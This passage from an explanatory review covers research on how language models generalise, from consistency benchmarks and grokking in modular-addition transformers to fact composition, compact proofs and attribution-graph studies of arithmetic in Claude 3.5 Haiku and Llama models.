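The models may have learned that every number in a school problem has a use, which is nearly always true in schoolbooks, and that would be a shortcut in the strict sense. But some of the added remarks make the question odd. In one problem about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, a careful person might wonder whether the donated items should count. A model could get this wrong by misjudging what the questioner wants, even if its arithmetic is sound.

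### What a model learns next

A model can predict something accurately without having learned the principle behind it. Astronomers could forecast the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained the ellipses with a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether models trained to predict planetary orbits also learned Newtonian mechanics. It does this by giving the models a new task to learn.

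The researchers measure inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to favour some rules over others when several fit the data. If three points on a graph lie in a line, one learner might continue the line while another draws a wave through the same points. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies determine everything that follows. A model that has learned this should need only a few examples of a new quantity, such as the force on a planet, to predict other cases using a rule based on those properties. It should also treat two planetary systems alike if they have reached the same state by different paths. To test this, the researchers train the model a little further on each of many small artificial datasets that are consistent with the mechanics, then compare its predictions for unseen cases with what the mechanics would allow.

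The models predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to the new tasks. They behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

So accurate predictions of orbits are poor evidence that a model has learned the laws of motion. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the models made those predictions, because further training changes a model and the test measures what it readily learns next. It also doesn't show that the models' method was bad. Continuing an ellipse is a good way to predict where a planet will be next month, and is a problem only if someone relies on the same model to calculate forces.

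### How consistent the models of 2026 are

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models still made mistakes on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that require the same skill but use different names, wording or images.

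The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers also asked every question six times and calculated the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, 16 answers in all, would all be right. By this measure, the five models averaged 86 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. The measure is strict because a single mistake in a family's 24 answers cuts its score to a third, since only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at that question avoid the mistake.

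If a model made errors at random on 3 percent of its answers, it would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The top models got all 16 right much more often than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. In most of the families where one of the better models failed, it failed on just one of the four questions, and models from different companies often failed on the same one. For one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong at least once, while the other three versions caused few errors. A model can evidently have a method that works and still not apply it successfully to a slightly different question.

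About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, mostly from misjudging positions or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its score rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. Smaller models also made mistakes in simple procedures on text. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different answer.

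The errors that the older tests were designed to catch are now rarer but still occur. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, such as a well-known riddle with its key condition altered. These errors made up less than 1 percent of all answers, although many of the questions had no familiar version. The top nine models were fully consistent on 83 to 98 percent of the mathematical and rule-following question families, and current models almost always solve the logical deduction questions. These questions differ from those used in 2019, 2023 and 2024, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the old results are a poor guide to current models.

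Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those in everyday use. A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second one agreed with it in 84 percent of cases. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but they weren't given the variants or asked to repeat the exam, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

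### What a pattern of errors can settle

Behavioural tests work best for refuting claims about a model's method. For example, BERT got every swapped pair wrong, which is hard to explain if it judged inferences by their grammar. A few well-chosen questions can be enough to refute such a claim, and the tester doesn't need access to the model's activations.

The tests can also measure how reliable a model is on the variations they include. Researchers have used variants of olympiad problems this way to label models as robust or brittle. If a model correctly answered many random versions of the phone question, that would show its error rate is low, but only for that template and range of numbers.

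Researchers can only test variations they have thought of, so a shortcut that nobody suspects can go undetected through any number of these tests. McCoy and colleagues suspected word matching before they wrote their sentences, and Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had already posted on social media. Kelly and colleagues withhold 432 of their 544 questions to keep them out of training data.

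Passing a test doesn't show which method the model used, either. Wu and colleagues warn that a model may translate some altered tasks back into the familiar version and solve that from memory. They consider this harder in arithmetic, but even there more than one method is possible. A model that adds 25 and 36 in base 9 might follow the rules of base 9 and carry at nine. It might also convert the numbers to 23 and 33 in base 10, recall that they add up to 56, and convert that back. Both methods give 62, and if the model made no mistakes, they would give the same answer to every other sum too.

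## Small models whose whole method can be worked out

Two methods of adding in base 9 can agree on every sum, so researchers have to look inside a model to tell which one it uses. This is easiest in very small models. Researchers train tiny transformers from scratch on tasks with a known solution and control exactly what the training data contain. They can then study every part of the model and, if the task has few enough questions, check its answer to each one. This lets them directly test whether a model's mechanism explains how it generalises, because they can work out how the model answers, predict which new questions it will get right, and check the predictions.

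### Addition on a circle

The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of them, and it eventually answered nearly all the rest correctly.

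The model receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. During training it learned to arrange the numbers around circles. Each circle has a whole-number frequency k, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the model represents it by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 1 the numbers would run in order around the circle, as on a clock face, while with k = 14 each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The model relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

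To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. Its attention and MLP layers do this by multiplying coordinates, following two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step scores every candidate answer c. For each frequency, the model computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

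and then adds up the results. A cosine is never more than 1, and here it equals 1 only if c is the right answer. The table works this out for 100 + 50, counting all five frequencies equally, although the real model gives some more weight than others.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
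| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does. With only one frequency, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one would be much smaller, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. But different wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one at each frequency, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in three ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the scores the model gives to every candidate answer across all questions. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the model's output, its performance fell to chance. When they kept only those frequencies, the model's loss, which is lower when it gives more probability to the right answers, fell by 70 percent. These results are unusually good evidence that the explanation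 is faithful, because they cover the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out as well as the parts it includes.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP layer computes but not how. The paper works out the missing step for a closely related model and supports its explanation with a formal proof.

### Grokking

After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the model had memorised the answers, but it hadn't yet learned this method and still got most new questions wrong. Its accuracy on new questions rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

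Once they knew the final mechanism, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the model. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output and checked how well the model did. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and checked how well it did on the training questions. Removing them should hardly affect a model that has only memorised its answers, but a model that uses the circles should do badly.

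Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The model was gradually replacing memorised answers with the circle method. It did well on new questions only in the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, when it removed what was left of the memorised solution.

The likely cause is weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking a model's weights unless they help to reduce errors. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising about 3,830 separate answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the models never moved beyond memorising. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account for simple two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes the frequencies the final solution doesn't need.

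So for thousands of passes, the internal measures showed progress that no test of the model's answers would have revealed. But the researchers worked in hindsight, since they took the five frequencies from the finished model. They acknowledge they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar models on a clock with 59 hours and found what looked like a different method. They call the one described above the Clock. In the other, the Pizza, the model places the two numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle:

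midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this point depends only on the sum, so the model can read off the answer from it, much as you might check which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The score for a candidate c comes to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first weakens the signal as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. A model that uses the Pizza needs several circles, so that numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another.

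The two methods should therefore fail in different ways. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza model with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. A Clock model left with one circle showed no such pattern. With all their circles, both models got every question right.

The method a model learned depended on its width and on how freely it could use attention. Many models used neither method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the others mostly unexplained.

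Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied one model of each type that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at whole groups of neurons with the same frequency instead of single neurons. In both models, the inputs to these groups formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that models of both types carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

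Part of this disagreement is about how much detail a description needs before two methods count as different. But researchers could see every number in these one-layer models and still took nearly two years to find that the two methods might be the same, so larger models will probably be harder to interpret. Who is right matters little in this case, because anyone can run the model on all 3,481 questions and confirm that its answers are correct.

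### Chaining two facts

The new questions in modular addition use the same 113 symbols as the training questions, so the two sets are much alike. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, each of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on many two-step facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model had to answer in one forward pass, without writing down the middle step.

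The researchers kept 5 percent of the single facts out of every two-step example, so the model learned those facts only on their own. They then tested it on new combinations of the other 95 percent (in-distribution) and on combinations of the 5 percent (out-of-distribution).

The model grokked the in-distribution questions. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when it answered at most 9.2 percent of the new combinations correctly, and became nearly perfect on them after roughly 50 times as much training. But after two million steps, it still had not learned to combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

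To find out why, Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact and produce "Michelle" by layer 5. The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Layers don't share their weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training puts a copy there only if the fact appears as the second step in some training example. This never happens for the 5 percent, so the model still finds "Michelle" but its upper layers can't look up her year of birth.

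The same reasoning explains why the model groks. Memorising everything would mean storing the 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step ones. The two-stage method stores at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total, so weight decay favours it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare entities, for example to say which of two people is older. This task also requires two facts, but the model succeeded even with people whose ages it had never had to compare in training. Its lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and its upper layers only compare them. The model therefore needs just one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, whether or not it used that fact for comparisons in training.

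If this account is right, a model whose upper and lower layers share weights should be able to combine any facts it knows, because a fact stored in one place would be available in both. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the model did begin to answer the out-of-distribution questions, though much more slowly than the others.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an almost identical model and the same amount of data, but tested the first and second facts separately. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary model and of "looped" models, whose upper and lower halves share weights. The last column is for a looped model trained on real facts about people, taken from the online database Wikidata.

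| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model | Looped model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned only on its own | Used in two-step training | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Used in two-step training | Learned only on its own | about 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Learned only on its own | Learned only on its own | about 0% | 84% | 66% |

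The ordinary model fails only when it learned the second fact in isolation, as Wang and colleagues' account implies. Zhang and colleagues explain why training on single facts doesn't teach those facts to the upper layers. When the model trains on "Michelle was born in 1964", the lower layers already produce "1964", and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive "Michelle" and must retrieve the year, which they were never trained to do for that fact.

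Two experiments support this. In the first, a linear function could predict the model's final activation almost perfectly from its layer 5 activation for single facts, so the upper layers did little more than convert the answer into output. The fit was clearly worse for two-step questions. In the second, the researchers stopped the upper layers from using attention to fetch information about the entity. This hardly affected accuracy on single facts, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

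They tested two fixes. The first gave the upper layers extra training on the missing facts, presented as the internal activations those layers would receive in a two-step question. The model got much better at combining the facts, although this training included no two-step answers. The second was the looped design, which forces the model to represent "Michelle" midway through its computation in much the same form as when the name appears in the text.

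Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues found the same contrast in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). Their ordinary eight-layer model identified the middle entity but could not take the second step, while a four-layer block applied twice learned to do so. Repeating the block more times allowed longer chains than any in training, but too many repetitions made the answers worse. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that an ordinary looped transformer was still far from perfect, especially on a set of facts that it had never had to combine in training.

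Writing out the middle step works better. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to do this reached nearly 100 percent on the hardest questions. Once the model has written "Michelle", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so the lower layers can look up the rest. Looping gives some of the same benefit but leaves no text for people to read. Looping is a form of the "recurrent depth" that OpenAI reportedly planned for GPT-6 Astra.

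A late jump in accuracy doesn't show by itself that a model has learned the two-stage method, so researchers still have to look inside the model. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that some models that have grokked do not reason through a two-stage circuit, and that such a circuit can form without grokking.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In a very small model, an account of the mechanism can lead to a guarantee about the model's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy (99.92 percent on average), but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers wanted shorter proofs of a minimum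 accuracy.

In these models, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number dominates. The model then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge lets one calculation cover many inputs. For the input 5, 17, 62, 40, the output is a weighted mixture of what the four numbers contribute. The researchers proved that if the model is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 62, 40 and 17, 17, 62, 40, it must also be right on this one. They therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and could assume the least favourable order for each. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. The missing 4.6 points are inputs the proof doesn't cover, though the model may still be right on them.

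Shorter proofs used more of the explanation. Some replaced the full table of attention scores with a single rule, that larger numbers get more attention, and assumed the worst case for any deviation from it. The best of these took about four million operations and guaranteed 67.5 percent accuracy on average, while some less careful versions guaranteed almost none.

Better understanding makes proofs shorter because a proof must account for everything the explanation leaves out. It can check those parts case by case, which makes the proof longer, or assume that they do as much harm as possible, which lowers the guarantee. The guarantee is also a test of the explanation. Proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees for models whose attention followed the single rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any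 mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

The method works poorly when an explanation has many small errors. Suppose it is off by one unit in each of a hundred places. If the errors are unrelated, most of them will cancel, leaving a total error of about ten units. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign and adding up to a hundred, unless someone can show why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A large language model multiplies many more matrices. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest that people may have to accept estimates of what typically happens instead of strict guarantees.

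A proof also needs exact definitions of a correct answer and a valid input. These are easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write them for giving legal advice.

### From small models to large ones

The composition experiments are the best evidence here that knowing a model's mechanism can justify conclusions about how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. The mechanism explains which questions the model will fail, why a similar-looking task causes no difficulty, and what change to the model would help. A separate group has since obtained similar results. Modular addition is weaker evidence because the new questions were so similar to the old ones. Small models trained to match brackets are a better test, since researchers can choose new inputs for which different methods give different answers.

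All these models learned one narrow task, so no other mechanism was likely to override the one under study. A large model may have several ways to answer the same question. In the Dallas example, it could first recall that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin.

Real training data also differ from the data in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that the model needed more than five two-step examples per fact before it would grok. One well-known collection of real questions has only about one such example for every two facts, and they had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata to get enough. However, a popular fact appears in thousands of different contexts in a large model's training data, and the model might well store it in several layers. The failure found in small models could be common in large ones, limited to obscure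 facts, or absent.

Small models are also easier to explain because researchers know what to look for. Someone who finds sines and cosines in a model that does clock arithmetic can guess what they are for. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work, and their measures of progress apply only to small networks trained on that task. Wang and colleagues accept that their experiments are some distance from practice, but say they prefer solid results about artificial models to doubtful ones about real models. That choice is reasonable, but researchers still have to examine a large model to learn whether it looks up facts in the same way.

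## Tracing the steps inside large language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but researchers can try to trace how it produced one particular word. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers that do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tests it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of tasks. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, as the model produced one output.

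### How to make an attribution graph

The researchers begin by training a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, whose own neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This substitute, a "cross-layer transcoder", produces nearly the same outputs from features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ:

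a(ℓ) = f(E(ℓ) h(ℓ))

MLP output at ℓ ≈ D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the model's activation, a(ℓ) lists how strongly each feature is active, and f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to match the original MLP outputs as closely as possible, with a penalty for using many features at once. Training doesn't label the features, so the researchers label each one by reading texts on which it is active and looking at which words it promotes.

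They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a "replacement model", which is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test texts, though these left out the easiest predictions. So the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they add an error term to correct the transcoder's output, and they copy the original model's attention weights instead of computing new ones. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

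With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

Whether a feature becomes active depends on the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3, and its weight to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.5. It contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If everything else contributes 0.5 in total, "Texas" supplies three-quarters of the input.

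A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it by removing the features that least influence the output. To measure a feature's influence, they convert the contributions to each feature into shares, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and add the products. If "Dallas" supplied 40 percent of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplied 30 percent of the input to "Austin", this path would give "Dallas" an influence of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A direct connection with a share of 0.05 would raise that to 0.17. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent.

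Hundreds of features may remain, and the researchers group these by hand. For example, when the 18-layer model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D matters for the abbreviation, so the researchers combine the three features into one box in the diagram.

Everything so far describes the substitute model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

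### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of some capital, and together these lead to "Austin". So the model seems to work out the state and then the capital in a single forward pass, without writing "Texas".

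But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model apparently has a memorised link between the two cities and uses it alongside the two-step method.

Interventions on the original model supported the two-step path. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. The swap mentioned earlier, which changed the answer to "Sacramento", used California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researchers activated these features while suppressing the "Texas" features. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked, but required a stronger intervention.

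The swap is good evidence that the model can use the intermediate step, but it doesn't show how much the model's answer normally depends on that step, because the researchers pushed the "Texas" features below zero, which never happens in an ordinary run. If the model relies mostly on the direct link for famous cities, a correct answer about Dallas is little evidence that it would answer correctly about a small town whose name rarely appears near that of its state capital. The small models described earlier failed on fact combinations of roughly this kind, and one graph for Dallas can't show whether a large model would too.

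There is independent evidence for the two steps, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same task in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons rather than a trained substitute for them. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

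### A rhyme and a diagnosis

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, helping to produce the "like" that sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

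Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any other position. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

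A medical case bears more directly on whether a model has good reasons. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and slightly raised liver enzymes. When they asked which one other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. The researchers had not mentioned preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the graph, the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked about loss of appetite, which fits those disorders.

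A doctor could accept that reasoning. The graph for another patient, a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, was harder to judge. Asking him about chest pain was sensible, but the model did so partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), which hardly any of his symptoms had activated. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They say the model often uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

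### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition of small numbers is easier to study because researchers can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, so they didn't have to guess a feature's meaning from a few examples.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92". Another path finds the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95.

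This works because an estimate doesn't have to be exact if the last digit is known. The method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, the closest number ending in 5, while an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is wrong by ten. The model doesn't need a separate record of the carried one.

The feature for "6 and 9" acts like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which most people have also memorised. The model needs features for particular combinations as an intermediate step because a single feature can't detect a sum such as 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. One that detected "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two sums, taken together, are the same as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least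 one of these would also reach the threshold, even though their answers are 4 and 6.

Interventions mostly had the expected effects. Suppressing the features for the first number's last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the 9 in the same way gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. When they suppressed the feature for "6 and 9", the model's answers spread over a range of about five.

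The same feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a list of scientific references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, which is the year the model predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model has to predict when it ended. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds similar overlap in Llama models between sums in symbols, words and code.

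This reuse is better evidence of generalisation than another correct sum would be, because the model applies the same internal part to tasks that look nothing alike. Some other mechanism must recognise that a list of references calls for addition and choose which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave that mechanism for future work.

### Heuristics or trigonometry

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into two main camps, one finding that the models use algorithms and the other that they use heuristics.

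In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case that language models do arithmetic with heuristics. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Activation patching showed that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later MLP layers were enough for most of the arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and these increases add up.

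To test this, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by rule. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the cases that activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with the cases the rule covers. In Llama3-8B, 91 percent of the most important neurons matched at least one rule. The researchers then silenced all the neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on questions to which the rule applied, and dropped less on other questions. It fell much further when they silenced neurons from several rules that applied to the same question.

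They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. They also looked at versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The heuristics built up gradually and were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. They found no sign of the late switch to a general method that researchers had seen in small models.

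Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They propose that the models use a version of the Clock method, which places numbers on circles and adds their angles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and there is also a straight-line component for size. Together these form a kind of helix:

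a → [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

On the circle with period 10, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly noisy reading might give 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods help to identify the right number.

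Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this helix to GPT-J's activations, then replaced the real activations with the fitted version. At the best layer, this restored about 86 percent as much of the right answer's score as the real activation did. A standard statistical summary with the same number of components restored 73 percent as much, and a polynomial 37 percent. They also found that, roughly, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn this into an answer.

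They couldn't determine how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect the MLPs use the formulas from school trigonometry that Nanda and colleagues described in a one-layer model, but they didn't isolate that calculation. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer.

### Can both be right?

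Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Some of it comes from describing the same thing in different ways. A wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 5 also peaks at 15, 25 and so on, so a neuron that follows this wave can also be described as responding to sums that end in 5. Likewise, a wave with a period of 100 can look like a rule that favours answers in a certain range.

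Ameisen and colleagues found elements of both the heuristics and the Clock in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of its features match the heuristics and also resemble more and less precise versions of the Clock's calculations. But features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95 don't fit the description in waves. The researchers also show how the rules feed into each other, which the idea of a bag leaves out, and they call the result a "graph of heuristics".

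Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to a reconciliation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than adding on a 12-month clock, even though it represents the months in a circle.

The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's activation from the month question into an ordinary sum, which often made the model answer 14. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made it answer "February". The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

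If this is right, a single neuron can look like a heuristic while the group carries out something like the trigonometric method, which would explain why researchers found good evidence for both accounts. The 28 neurons may not fully determine the answer, though. To change the model's answers by adjusting the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the adjustment ten times stronger than normal, which they take as a sign that other parts of the model also influence the result. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also argues, for a different task, that heuristics and exact calculation can coexist in one model.

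### Is this how a model should add?

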